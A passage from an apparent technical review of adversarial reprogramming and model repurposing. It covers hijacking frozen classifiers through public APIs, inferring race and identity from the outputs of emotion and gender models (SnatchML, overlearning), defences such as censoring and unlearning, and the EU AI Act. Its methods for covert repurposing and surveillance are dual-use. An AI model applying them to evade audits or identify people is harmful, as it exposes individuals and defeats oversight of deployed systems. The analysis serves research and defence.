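An attacker cannot change words by small amounts, as they can pixel values. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, therefore replaced the added pattern with a rule for translating tokens. For each position in a new-task text, the rule selects one token from the target model's vocabulary based on the five tokens around that position.

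If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, the rule first adds up five lists of scores:

$$h_i = \theta_1(t_{i-2}) + \theta_2(t_{i-1}) + \theta_3(t_i) + \theta_4(t_{i+1}) + \theta_5(t_{i+2})$$

The program consists of five tables, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_5$, one for each position. For each token that can appear at its position, a table lists a score for every token the model accepts. The rule then uses the softmax to turn the totals $h_i$ into probabilities and draws a token from them. A version that used only one token at a time, without its context, worked much worse. A full translation network would be more flexible, but translation might then take the attacker as much computing power as a classifier for the new task.

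Choosing a token is all-or-nothing, so gradient descent cannot optimize the choice directly. When Neekhara and colleagues had access to the model's weights, they fed in blends of tokens and gradually sharpened each blend until it was close to a single token. Without access to the weights, they used reinforcement learning. The program produces a text, and the model returns a label. If the label stands for the correct answer, the program receives a reward of +1 and becomes more likely to make similar choices. Otherwise, it receives −1. For this method, the attacker needs only the model's labels and its vocabulary.

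The researchers tested three common text classifier designs. They reprogrammed question classifiers to identify the language of surnames, surname classifiers to sort questions, and several classifiers, including ones for English film reviews, to judge whether Arabic tweets were positive or negative. The ranges below cover these different classifiers.

| New task | With weights | With labels only | One-layer network alone | Full network trained for the task |
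|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames, 5 languages | 97.0–99.7% | 81.0–93.5% | 71.5% | 99.8–99.9% |
| Questions, 6 types | 95.2–97.6% | 68.6–95.0% | 83.8% | 96.7–98.3% |
| Arabic tweets, 2 classes | 83.5–88.3% | 73.5–84.0% | 74.8% | 87.3–88.8% |

The one-layer network indicates how well a model about as simple as the translation rule could do by itself. With access to the weights, reprogramming beat it in all 15 combinations of classifier and new task, so the frozen models contributed useful computation. With access only to labels, an attacker would have done better in three of the 15 combinations by training the one-layer network instead. Neekhara and colleagues also report that the label-only method needed careful tuning.

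The translated texts are nonsense, but some contain words that fit the label the classifier gave them. For example, the program turned the surname "Murphy" into a string that included "world", "city" and "university". The question classifier labelled the string a question about a location, the label that stood for "Scottish". The program also produced location words for the Polish surname "Maly", so the classifier gave the wrong answer.

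### Text and DNA as pictures

The new task can use a different kind of data from the original. In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021) made ImageNet models classify text and DNA. Their program is a dictionary of small coloured tiles, one for each word or DNA letter. To submit a sentence, the attacker looks up the tile for each word and arranges the tiles in rows. An image of 384 by 384 pixels holds 576 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. Gradient descent chooses the tiles' colours while the model stays frozen.

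The table shows their results for EfficientNet, one of four classifiers they tested. The hidden version adds the tiles faintly to a photograph, changing each pixel by at most a tenth of its range. The last two columns give the best results from simple methods that count words or short sequences and from neural networks the researchers trained from scratch for each task.

| New task | Classes | Visible program | Hidden program | Counting method | Trained network |
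|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, sentiment | 2 | 93.5% | 81.2% | 92.9% | 95.9% |
| Film reviews, sentiment | 2 | 87.3% | 81.4% | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| News articles, topic | 4 | 90.5% | 84.0% | 90.9% | 92.1% |
| Wikipedia articles, category | 14 | 96.8% | 79.5% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| DNA, splice junctions | 3 | 92.0% | 91.6% | 72.2% | 93.3% |
| DNA, binding to H3 proteins | 2 | 80.2% | 75.4% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

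The text results are less impressive when compared with those of the counting methods, which did slightly better on three of the four text tasks. A film review that contains "dreadful" is probably negative, and a counting method can detect such words. Splice junctions, the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of a gene, are a better test because the order of the letters matters. On this task, EfficientNet beat the counting method by about 20 percentage points.

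A vision transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches, did even better on the splice junctions, scoring 95.3%. That was two points above the best network trained from scratch, but the test set had only 490 sequences, so the lead is about ten sequences. On the other DNA task, the same model scored 82.6%, still below the network trained from scratch.

Hiding the program barely changed accuracy on splice junctions but lowered it by 17 points on Wikipedia articles. On every task except splice junctions, the hidden EfficientNet program did worse than the counting method, so an attacker would gain only access to somebody else's computer there.

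The researchers usually assigned ten ImageNet labels to each answer. During fitting, they gave each answer the highest score among its ten labels. Once the program was ready, they needed only the classifier's top label. To test a model with fewer labels than the new task needs, they fitted a small formula that converted the probabilities of just three ImageNet labels into scores for the 14 Wikipedia categories. The vision transformer reached 96.3% and ResNet-50 reached 83.2%. Three probabilities can vary in enough combinations to distinguish 14 categories, which three labels alone could not do.

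On a graphics processor, the tile lookup took 0.2 milliseconds for a sequence of 500 tokens, compared with 2.2 and 13.9 milliseconds for the two text networks. These times leave out the image classifier's computation. An attacker would want somebody else to run the classifier, but an organisation running both parts itself would have to count that time too.

### Fitting a program through a public interface

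Many online services return a score for each label but keep the weights secret. The attacker can then calculate the loss but not its gradient. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, estimated the gradient by making small random changes to the program and observing how the loss changed. If $f(W)$ is the loss, their estimate is

$$\bar{g} = \frac{b}{q} \sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{f(W + \beta U_j) - f(W)}{\beta}\, U_j$$

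Each $U_j$ is a random direction, $\beta$ is the size of the step in that direction, $q$ is the number of directions tried and $b$ is a scaling constant. A direction's weight is positive if the step raises the loss and negative if it lowers it. The average therefore points roughly in the direction that increases the loss, so the update moves the program the opposite way.

This method requires many queries because, for every example, the service must process the current program and each of its $q$ altered versions. With ten random directions and the 20 examples per step used in these experiments, a single step takes 220 queries. Using fewer directions saves queries but makes the estimate less accurate.

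Tsai and colleagues used reprogramming constructively, to classify medical images when few labelled examples exist. They reprogrammed ImageNet classifiers to detect autism from maps of correlations between brain regions, grade eye damage caused by diabetes, and distinguish types of skin lesion. For autism, they placed a 200-by-200 correlation map in the middle of a 299-by-299 image. They assigned a group of ImageNet labels to each diagnosis. For example, the score for autism might be the average of the scores for "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead". They chose the groups by checking which labels the classifier already tended to give the medical images, which worked better than choosing at random.

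On all three tasks, they report higher accuracy than fine-tuning and results comparable to reprogramming with full access to the weights. The small amount of data is a likely reason for the advantage over fine-tuning. The frame around the brain map has about 148,000 adjustable numbers, while ResNet-50, one of the classifiers they used, has 25.6 million parameters. Adjusting millions of parameters on few examples can easily fit the model to chance patterns in the training set. The advantage may shrink or disappear when data are plentiful.

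### Model reprogramming and prompt tuning

This constructive use grew into the research field of model reprogramming. Ye and colleagues describe its basic idea as changing the task to suit the model instead of changing the model. Their survey's examples include speech models that classify time series and language models that fill gaps in protein sequences.

Prompt tuning is a similar technique. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In prompt tuning, a developer places extra embeddings before those of the user's text and adjusts them by gradient descent, without changing the model itself. The extra embeddings need not match any real words. Like the frame around the counting pictures, they are a learned pattern added to every input. Some versions also add learned values at deeper layers. Prompt tuning requires access to the model's internals, which an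 ordinary user of an online service lacks.

Researchers have used the same idea with models that connect pictures and text, which can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases like "a photo of a dog". The CoOp method replaces the hand-written part of the phrase with learned embeddings. Ye and colleagues say that learned changes usually perform better than hand-written prompts but typically need hundreds or thousands of examples, while a good written prompt can work with very few.

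Ye and colleagues found that adapting a vision transformer to satellite images by reprogramming required learning fewer values than most forms of fine-tuning. At each training step, however, the developer still has to run the whole model, and usually calculate gradients back through it, to improve even a small pattern. The clearest saving is in storage, because one copy of the model can serve many tasks, each with its own small program.

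According to the survey, reprogramming through the input can lag behind fine-tuning on smaller models but becomes competitive on larger ones. In one study it cites, reprogrammed models performed better than fine-tuned ones on data unlike their training examples. However, a learned program is often useless on any model except the one it was fitted to, and sometimes even on a later version of that model. Ye and colleagues also doubt that changing the input can supply a skill the model lacks entirely, such as advanced mathematics in a language model trained on little of it.

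Whether a reprogrammed model looks successful can depend on what it is compared with. An image classifier made to judge film reviews could be compared with a language model, a small network trained from scratch, or a fine-tuned version of the same classifier. The survey calls for standard tests for this reason. EfficientNet's score of 87.3% on film reviews, for example, is far above chance but below that of a method that counts words.

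### Reprogramming commercial services

Tsai and colleagues reprogrammed commercial image classification services from Clarifai and Microsoft for the autism task, using only the services' responses, for less than 24 dollars in total. The experiment shows that a paying customer can fit a program without inside help, but it is little evidence of how often criminals do the same.

An attack may also not be profitable, despite the low price. The attacker needs labelled examples of the new task, pays for queries during fitting, and may have to start again if the provider updates the model. For an easy task such as reading digits, training a small classifier would be simpler and would give the attacker a model nobody else could withdraw. Reprogramming makes more sense when the attacker has few examples, cannot train a comparable model, or wants the work to appear under somebody else's name.

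The provider may also notice the queries, because fitting a program through a public interface means submitting many slightly different versions of the same images. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* tests whether a defence designed for adversarial examples can detect such queries.

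## Reading a second task from a model's outputs and features

If a model's logits or feature vectors contain information about a second task, an attacker can submit ordinary inputs and work out the second task's answers from those numbers. The input map then leaves the inputs unchanged, and the attacker's effort goes into the output map.

### Overlearning

A model trained for a simple task often learns to recognise other things as well. Song and Shmatikov (2019) called this overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. In one of their examples, a network sorts photographs of faces by gender, but its feature vectors also reveal a good deal about each person's race and even their identity.

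Their attack applies to services that split a model in two to protect privacy. A phone runs the first layers on a photograph and sends the server only the resulting feature vector, not the photograph itself. To predict the race of the person pictured, an attacker at the server can collect other photographs of people whose race is known, run them through the same layers, and train a small network on the feature vectors. The researchers gave this attacker half as many training examples as the original model had. They took the feature vectors from a late layer, where one might expect the network to have kept only the information its own task needs.

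| Original task | What the attacker inferred | Always naming the commonest answer | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Gender from a face | Identity, 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene, 365 types | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Age of a tweet's author | Author, 151 people | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Score of a Yelp review | Author, 137 people | 15.9% | 33.1% |
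| Mortality index from medical records | Age, 9 bands | 16.0% | 32.5% |

Song and Shmatikov describe the inferred attributes as statistically uncorrelated with the original labels. That is nearly true of race and gender, but it cannot be true of identity and gender, because a person's identity determines their gender label. They report a correlation of 0.044 for that pair, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the usual formula would give 1. The error hardly weakens the result, because knowing someone's gender would only cut the list of 500 candidates by about half, and the attack picked the right person a third of the time.

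The attack inferred race with 61% to 62% accuracy even when the researchers trained the gender classifier on faces of a single race and tested it on four. They conjecture that complicated training data pushes a network towards general features. In support, they report that a classifier trained on photographs of 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of photographs of 50 people.

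Song and Shmatikov also repurposed the models by fine-tuning. They kept the trained early layers, attached new ones, and trained the combined model on a dataset 2% to 10% the size of the original. Compared with training from scratch on the same small dataset, this raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points for identifying people and 13 for identifying tweet authors. Three of the five results for medical records were slightly worse, although Song and Shmatikov write that the repurposed models always did better. The method needs none of the original training data, so deleting that data would not prevent it.

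A developer can try to remove an attribute from the feature vectors, which researchers call censoring. In one version, a second network tries to infer the attribute during training, and the main network is trained to make it fail. Another version limits how much information the feature vector can hold about the attribute and about the input in general. With the gender classifier, the second version cut accuracy at identifying people from 34% to 11%, while gender accuracy fell by about one point. With the scene classifier, it cut accuracy at recognizing scene types from 31% to 2%, while accuracy on the classifier's original task fell by under two points. Song and Shmatikov then trained a network to convert censored vectors back into something like uncensored ones, which raised accuracy only to 16% for identity and 3% for scene types.

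The paper concludes that censoring cannot suppress overlearning. That is too strong a claim for those two models, but censoring did fail elsewhere. The accuracy of race inference fell only from 62% to 53%, and a network that recognised people in photo albums dropped from 77% to 30% accuracy on its own task. A developer also has to name the unwanted attributes in advance and have training examples of them. Censoring one layer leaves the others available for fine-tuning, and censoring the earliest layers strongly enough could lower the gender classifier's accuracy by 45 points.

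### One stored reference for each answer

SnatchML, the method of Ghorbel and colleagues, does not train an attack network at all. The attacker needs one labelled example of each new-task class. They run each example through the model and store the output as a reference. For a new input, they compare the model's output with every reference and choose the class of the nearest one:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \ell_p, \qquad p = \arg\min_i \; \delta\big(\zeta(x_i), \zeta(x)\big)$$

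Here $x_i$ is the example of class $\ell_i$, and $\zeta$ is the model's logits or feature vector. The function $\delta$ is a distance measure, such as straight-line distance.

Suppose an emotion recogniser has three labels, and an operator has one stored photograph of each of two people, A and B. A camera then takes a picture of one of them.

| Image | Happy | Neutral | Surprised | Distance from new image |
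|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference for A | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.37 |
| Reference for B | 1.8 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 1.77 |
| New image | 1.9 | 0.3 | −0.7 | |

The distance from A is

$$\sqrt{(1.9-2.0)^2 + (0.3-0.5)^2 + (-0.7+1.0)^2} = \sqrt{0.14} \approx 0.37$$

The model labels all three images "happy", so the label alone doesn't distinguish A from B. But the lower scores differ. A's reference image has a small score for "neutral", while B's has a small score for "surprised". The new image's scores are much closer to those of A's reference, so the operator identifies the person as A.

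This works only if the logits for different pictures of the same person are more alike than the logits for pictures of different people. If A were frowning in the new picture, all three scores might change and could be closer to B's reference than to A's. Training a model to recognise emotions makes the attack harder because the logits come to depend on the expression. Feature vectors usually contain more numbers than logits and keep more of the details that an emotion label does not need.

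Mistakes are more likely when there are more references to choose between. Ghorbel and colleagues tested this with networks trained to read between two and ten different digits, using the networks to identify between four and 40 people. Accuracy generally fell as the ratio of people to digits rose, but one network still identified over 80% of the pictures correctly with five times as many people as digits.

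### Successes and weak results

The main experiments used small image networks. The ranges below cover three network designs in the first three rows and four in the others, all without any defence.

| Original task | New task | Random guessing | Using logits | Using features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Identity, people from the training collection | about 1% | 15–30% | 18–33% |
| Emotion | Identity, 40 new people | 2.5% | 7–32% | 8–56% |
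| Pneumonia or healthy | Viral or bacterial infection | 50% | 54–76% | 75–79% |
| Age group | Gender | 50% | 55–61% | 57–63% |
| Gender | Ethnicity, 5 groups | 20% | 27–30% | 31–41% |

Emotion recognisers therefore carried information about identity, but how much of it the attack could use depended heavily on the network. With MobileNet, a compact design, the attack correctly identified the 40 new people less than 8% of the time. For people in the training collection, the researchers used pictures that the network had not trained on.

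Some percentages in the paper's text are higher than those in its tables. For identifying people from the training collection with one network, the text gives over 40%, but the table's best value is 33%. For identifying the 40 new people with two networks, the text gives over 60%, but the table's best value is 56%. Different training runs might explain the gap, but the table's values are the more cautious estimates.

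The pneumonia figures for ResNet-9, the most successful network on that task, are inconsistent. The text gives 76% for features and 78% for logits, but the table gives 79% for features and 76% for logits. A later table gives 60% for the undefended logit attack on the same design. The logit result probably depends a good deal on the training run or the choice of reference images, since it differs by 16 points between the two tables. The 50% chance level also assumes that an attacker ignores how common each infection is. If bacterial cases made up 60% of the test images, someone could score 60% by always answering "bacterial".

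Unequal groups matter even more for ethnicity. Ghorbel and colleagues compare their results with 20%, the score expected from guessing at random among five groups. Song and Shmatikov used the same collection of faces and found that always naming the most common race scored 42.5%. If the two test sets had a similar make-up, that approach would beat all of SnatchML's ethnicity results, including the best, 41.5% from age classifiers. The gender results are only slightly better by this standard, because the most common gender made up 52% of Song and Shmatikov's images.

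SnatchML's weak results on ethnicity are not good evidence that a better-equipped attacker could not infer ethnicity from a gender classifier. A single reference image can represent one person fairly well, but it is a poor representative of a large and varied group. Song and Shmatikov's trained attack, which used thousands of labelled examples, inferred race from a gender classifier with 62% accuracy.

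Ghorbel and colleagues also tried networks that classify heart rhythms from electrical recordings. In one test, they used a rhythm classifier's logits to identify which of 90 people a recording came from. The right person's reference was the nearest 30% of the time and among the nearest five 54% of the time. The paper gives the chance of a correct random guess as 0.11%, but for 90 people it is 1.1%, so the attack did about 27 times better than chance.

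When the researchers gave these heart-rhythm networks recordings of spoken digits, 23% to 26% of the answers were right, compared with 10% by chance. The correct digit was among the five nearest references 61% to 64% of the time, but five random guesses out of ten digits would include it half the time. Some information about speech evidently survives in a heart-rhythm classifier's output, but the accuracy is far too low for an attacker to transcribe a telephone number.

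The highest scores came from tests that simulate an operator who has only passport-style photographs with neutral expressions. One emotion recogniser identified nearly all the pictures of nine celebrities and 47 computer-generated people. These tests were probably too easy, since networks trained on ImageNet photographs scored 100% on both collections. An image generator had made the celebrities' emotional pictures from their neutral ones, so a picture and its reference may have shared many details besides the face.

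An ImageNet network reached 91% with features on the 40 new people, compared with 56% for the best emotion recogniser. The attack therefore does not need a model that has learned about faces, and it worked to some extent even on networks with random weights. Ghorbel and colleagues compare SnatchML with random guessing, adversarial reprogramming and models openly trained for both tasks. They do not compare it with matching the pictures' raw pixels, which would show how much the model adds to the nearest-reference rule.

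### Smaller models and deliberate unlearning

Ghorbel and colleagues propose two defences that a developer could apply during training. One is to use a smaller network, which has less spare capacity for other tasks. They had found that making emotion recognisers wider tended to improve identification, by around 13% for one design. To choose a smaller network, they tried 14 reduced widths and picked the best compromise between accuracy on the original task and number of parameters. A developer can do this without knowing what an attacker might want.

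For ResNet-9, the procedure cut the layers to a tenth of their original width, which removed roughly 99% of the weights. The network lost only 0.2 points on each original task. The table gives the attack's accuracy before and after this change.

| New task | Logits | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, people from the training collection | 26% → 22% | 29% → 29% |
| Identity, 40 new people | 23% → 14% | 48% → 36% |
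| Viral or bacterial infection | 76% → 54% | 79% → 76% |

Compression brought the logit attack on infection type close to chance but barely affected the feature attack. Compression would therefore do more to stop an outside customer who receives only scores than a hospital that runs the model on its own computers. Even the protection against customers is uncertain, because the undefended logit attack scored 60% in another run. On a different network, the logit attack on infection type improved slightly after compression, from 54% to 56%.

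The paper's text describes these results as falls of 29% for identifying new people and 38% for infection type. For the logit attack, the two figures are swapped. Both are also relative to the starting value, so a fall from 76% to 54%, which is 22 percentage points, is given as 29%.

The other defence, meta-unlearning, trains a model to be good at one task and bad at another. Each round has two steps:

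$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{original}}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta')$$

The first step calculates parameters $\theta'$ that would reduce the loss on the original task. The second moves the parameters in the direction that increases the loss on the unwanted task. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of each step. Ghorbel and colleagues used a much smaller step size for unlearning because a large one ruined performance on the original task.

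Tests of the defence used SnatchML with logits and a stronger attacker who trains a neural network for the new task. The new tasks were identifying people with emotion recognisers, inferring ethnicity with gender classifiers, and finding the type of infection with pneumonia classifiers.

| Defended model | Original task | Trained attack | SnatchML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, 2D-CNN | 94% → 67% | 84% → 12% | 29% → 33% |
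| Emotion, ResNet-9 | 95% → 62% | 41% → 11% | 21% → 27% |
| Emotion, MobileNet | 93% → 77% | 65% → 50% | 24% → 23% |
| Gender, 2D-CNN | 87% → 65% | 51% → 15% | 29% → 27% |
| Gender, ResNet-9 | 88% → 76% | 44% → 16% | 28% → 32% |
| Gender, MobileNet | 85% → 67% | 46% → 45% | 29% → 30% |
| Pneumonia, 2D-CNN | 80% → 63% | 70% → 38% | 54% → 62% |
| Pneumonia, ResNet-9 | 83% → 84% | 65% → 65% | 60% → 63% |
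| Pneumonia, MobileNet | 79% → 75% | 67% → 59% | 66% → 60% |

Meta-unlearning failed as a defence against SnatchML. The attack worked better in six of the nine cases, and eight of the nine models became worse at their original task. One gender classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 65%, which makes it hardly worth deploying.

The trained attack's accuracy fell much more, but one of its largest falls, to 38%, is misleading. There are only two types of infection, so an attacker could reverse every answer and be right 62% of the time. Unlearning may have made the attack wrong more often than right without removing the information. Like censoring, unlearning also requires the developer to foresee the unwanted task and have labelled examples of it.

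A service can also return only the top few scores, which should weaken the attack, or only the label, which should weaken it further. When Ghorbel and colleagues used only some of an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 logits, starting with the highest, SnatchML became more accurate as they used more, up to about 100. Neither restriction affects a deployer who can read the feature vectors directly.

### Does regulation assume that a model learns only its task?

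A deployer who uses SnatchML covertly can pass many of the checks an auditor might make, because the vendor's model and the video stay unchanged. The deployer adds only a list of stored outputs and a short comparison program, and can keep both on another computer.

Ghorbel and colleagues argue that this undermines laws that grade AI systems by the task they perform, such as the EU AI Act, which they say tacitly assumes that a model trained for one task is unlikely to learn another. Song and Shmatikov had earlier raised a similar problem for the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which requires organisations to disclose their purposes for collecting personal data. Nobody can list everything a trained model has learned, so they think the law cannot regulate learning itself as a purpose. They recommend that regulators accept that models may recognise sensitive attributes, and govern how people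 apply those models.

The AI Act is closer to that recommendation than Ghorbel and colleagues suggest. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which lists the Act's definitions, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This definition doesn't depend on what a network has learned, so it would work the same way if every emotion recogniser could also identify people. The Act also defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", so its drafters cannot have assumed that a model learns only one.

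The Act also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems must consider such misuse in their risk management. Now that researchers have published a way to identify people with an emotion recogniser, a vendor would find it hard to call this use unforeseeable.

However, foreseeable misuse does not automatically change a system's legal category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define misuse as falling outside the intended purpose. But if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything, its intended purpose includes high-risk uses, particularly feasible and foreseeable ones. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing encourages them. The guidelines are not binding,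 and the Commission published this version for comment.

Part of the objection still holds. If a vendor describes a narrow purpose clearly and consistently, that description determines the product's risk classification, whatever else the model could do. A hidden ability to recognise faces, for example, would not by itself make a low-risk product high-risk. The law applies to that ability mainly when somebody uses it.

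According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis by a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose chat system to filter job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the purpose, even if it made no technical changes. By the same reasoning, a deployer who used a frozen model for a new high-risk purpose would also take on a provider's duties.

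Emotion recognition is less straightforward because the Act already lists it as a high-risk use, so the rule about a system becoming high-risk does not apply. A different rule covers a "substantial modification" of a system that is already high-risk, and CERRE considers that a shift from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. But the Act defines a substantial modification as a change to the system, and a covert operator could argue that the system has not changed because the model and the video are the same as before.

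The argument looks weak because an AI system can include more than its model. The stored references and the comparison program are new parts with a new function. The Act defines biometric identification as automated recognition that establishes who someone is by comparing their biometric data with data stored about individuals. SnatchML used with a list of known people seems to fit this definition. A regulator could therefore treat the combination as a separate identification system, although no court has to accept this reading. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on changes of purpose.

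In many places in the EU, an emotion recogniser would also be poor cover for secretly identifying people. The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, so an employer could not present it as the harmless official use. Elsewhere, deployers have had to tell people about emotion recognition since August 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*. A sign about it would not reveal that the operator was also identifying people, but it might prompt questions. The Act's main duties for listed high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027.

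Enforcement is harder than classification. CERRE finds that a company that modifies a system has no direct duty to notify the original provider, who may know little about how customers use the system. Since July 2026, Article 25 has expressly required the original provider to tell a new provider about known limitations and failure modes, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. That helps a company that openly adopts a new purpose, but a covert operator will not ask for the information. To find the second use, an inspector would have to examine what the operator stores and what it does with the model's outputs, because the model and its paperwork could both be in order.

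## Whether repurposing depends on what the model has learned

Repurposing could work for two reasons. A model may have learned skills that resemble the new task, as when an emotion recogniser that has learned about faces also helps to tell people apart. Or a large network may compute so many different things that suitable input and output maps can use some of them, whatever the network has learned. Ye and colleagues build the first explanation into their definition of reprogrammability, which requires the new task to fit into the model's "learned feature space". If the second explanation is right, a network with random weights should do nearly as well as a trained one.

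### Scrambled digits and untrained networks

Elsayed and colleagues tested the resemblance explanation by scrambling the pixels of every MNIST digit in the same fixed order and fitting new frames for their six ImageNet classifiers. They also tried to reprogram versions of the six models that had random weights, using unscrambled digits.

| Network | Ordinary digits | Scrambled digits | Ordinary digits, random weights |
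|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.53% | 97.09% | 45.39% |
| Inception V4 | 96.46% | 97.15% | 18.61% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.44% | 96.83% | 11.35% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.34% | 96.91% | 10.32% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.64% | 96.78% | 17.56% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 94.96% | 97.17% | 93.25% |

Scrambling the digits raised accuracy for four of the six networks. The scrambled digits look nothing like photographs, so skill at recognising shapes cannot explain these results. However, scrambled digits are still easy to classify. A simple method that gives each pixel its own weight would do equally well on ordinary and scrambled digits, because it ignores where the pixels are. The networks may only have had to preserve enough information about individual pixels for such a method to work. Scrambled CIFAR-10 pictures would have been a harder test, but Elsayed and colleagues do not report one.

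The results for networks with random weights seem to suggest that repurposing does depend on what the model has learned, since five of the six scored between 10% and 45%. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the original task matters, but they also suggested that the random weights may simply have been badly scaled. If each of 50 layers shrinks the signal to 80% of its size, only about one part in 70,000 remains, which leaves very little signal for gradient descent to use. The sixth network, ResNet V2 50, scored 93% with random weights, within two points of its trained version, so training cannot be strictly necessary for this task.

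Englert and Lazić also tested random networks with better-scaled signals. Their six image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale signals using a recorded mean and variance. In a new network, these layers have default values that leave the signals unchanged. Englert and Lazić passed 50 images of random noise, and no real pictures, through each random network to record a mean and variance for each layer, then froze the whole network.

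They also combined the digit and the program differently, enlarging each digit to the full size of the image and blending it with the program so that the digit contributed only about 4.6% of the mixture. Averaged over five random networks of each design, accuracy was then between 88.8% and 91.8% for five of the designs and 72.0% for ResNet-152V2. Englert and Lazić tried several blending ratios and quote results for one that worked well, so these figures may be slightly optimistic.

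The random networks must have classified the digits even though they had learned nothing, because blending every digit with the same program and translating labels with a fixed list cannot classify anything on their own. Training still seems to help, since Inception V3 misclassified about 10% of the digits with random weights, compared with 2.5% for the trained version that Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed with a frame.

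### A proof for random networks

Englert and Lazić also proved that someone can reprogram a simple kind of random network. It has $k$ ReLU units in one hidden layer and computes

$$N(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j \,\text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x)$$

The input $x$ contains $d$ numbers. The weights $w_j$ are random, and each $a_j$ has the same magnitude but a random sign. The new task is to distinguish two classes of black-and-white pictures. Pictures in one class are noisy copies of a pattern $\phi$ of positive and negative values, and pictures in the other are noisy copies of $-\phi$. The noise flips the sign of each value with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tau$, so the classes are hard to tell apart when $\tau$ is small. The sign of the network's output determines the predicted class.

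A unit helps with this task if it responds to the first class and raises the output, or responds to the second class and lowers it. About half of the random units help and the rest hurt, so on average the unmodified network does no better than guessing.

Adding a program $p$ changes the number that reaches unit $j$ from $w_j \cdot x$ to $w_j \cdot x + w_j \cdot p$. Englert and Lazić choose $p$ so that $w_j \cdot p$ is 0 for every helpful unit and negative for every unhelpful one. This leaves the helpful units unchanged and reduces the output of the rest, sometimes to zero. Finding $p$ requires solving $k$ equations with $d$ unknowns, so they assume that $k$ is no greater than $d$, which makes a solution almost certain to exist. They prove that the expected accuracy approaches 100% as $d$ grows, provided that the pictures' values do not grow too quickly and that $1/\tau$ grows more slowly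 than $\sqrt{k}$.

The proof covers a very easy task. Constructing $p$ requires knowing $\phi$, and anyone who knows $\phi$ could classify a picture by multiplying it by $\phi$, value by value, adding up the results and checking the sign. The proof does not show whether gradient descent would find such a program, or whether one exists for deeper networks.

In another result, training makes reprogramming fail. Suppose the same kind of network trains indefinitely, in tiny steps, on two classes that are very easy to separate. Englert and Lazić prove that each unit ends up pointing in one of two directions or fades to nothing. A program then has much less variety to choose from. If the new pattern points to the wrong side of what the network has learned, no program can achieve an accuracy above

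$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\, e^{-2 d \tau^2 \cos^2 \beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the angle between $\phi$ and the difference between the two learned directions. With 10,000 inputs, $\tau = 0.05$ and an angle of 120 degrees, this limit is barely above 50%.

For a randomly chosen pattern with 10,000 values, this limit would be above 99%, because the pattern would be almost at right angles to the learned difference, with a cosine of around 0.01 in size. The result therefore matters mainly when the new task is similar to the original one but has its labels reversed. An attacker who is free to swap the two labels after seeing the task can avoid the limit. Englert and Lazić leave it to future experiments to check whether long training causes failures in practice.

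### Which trained networks resist reprogramming

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, expected a small network that reads handwritten Chinese digits to be easy to reprogram for Arabic digits, but it reached only 19% accuracy. They then tested 14 combinations of network, training data and new task. Their results for AlexNet, an older image classifier, show how much the training data mattered when the design stayed the same.

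| AlexNet's original training | Arabic digits (MNIST) | Chinese digits |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 20.5% | 28.7% |
| The other kind of digit | 21.8% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 90.1% | 97.2% |

Repurposing AlexNet for Arabic digits worked hardly better when it had been trained on Chinese digits than when it had random weights, although the two tasks are very similar. Training on photographs was far more useful. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a large network trained on a small, simple dataset still computes a simple function, which leaves little for a program to exploit. The comparison supports this explanation, but it does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because the training sets contained 7,000 Chinese digits and about 1.2 million photographs.

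The figures for random weights probably understate what random networks can do. An untrained EfficientNet scored 11.8% on MNIST in these tests, while Englert and Lazić's random EfficientNet scored 91.8% after they set its normalisation layers. The two teams also combined the digits with the program in different ways, so the normalisation settings may not explain the whole difference.

The analysis that traces success to the size of the average input gradient is also the work of Zheng and colleagues. Let $L(\delta)$ be the average loss with program $\delta$, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and let $g$ be the average of the new-task examples' gradients $g_i$. If the loss changes in a straight line, then

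$$L(\delta) \approx L(0) + \delta \cdot g$$

The best program sets each value to 1 or −1, opposite in sign to the matching value in $g$. It reduces the loss by $\|g\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $g$. To measure how much the individual gradients cancel, the researchers use

$$r = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\text{average of } \|g_i\|_1}$$

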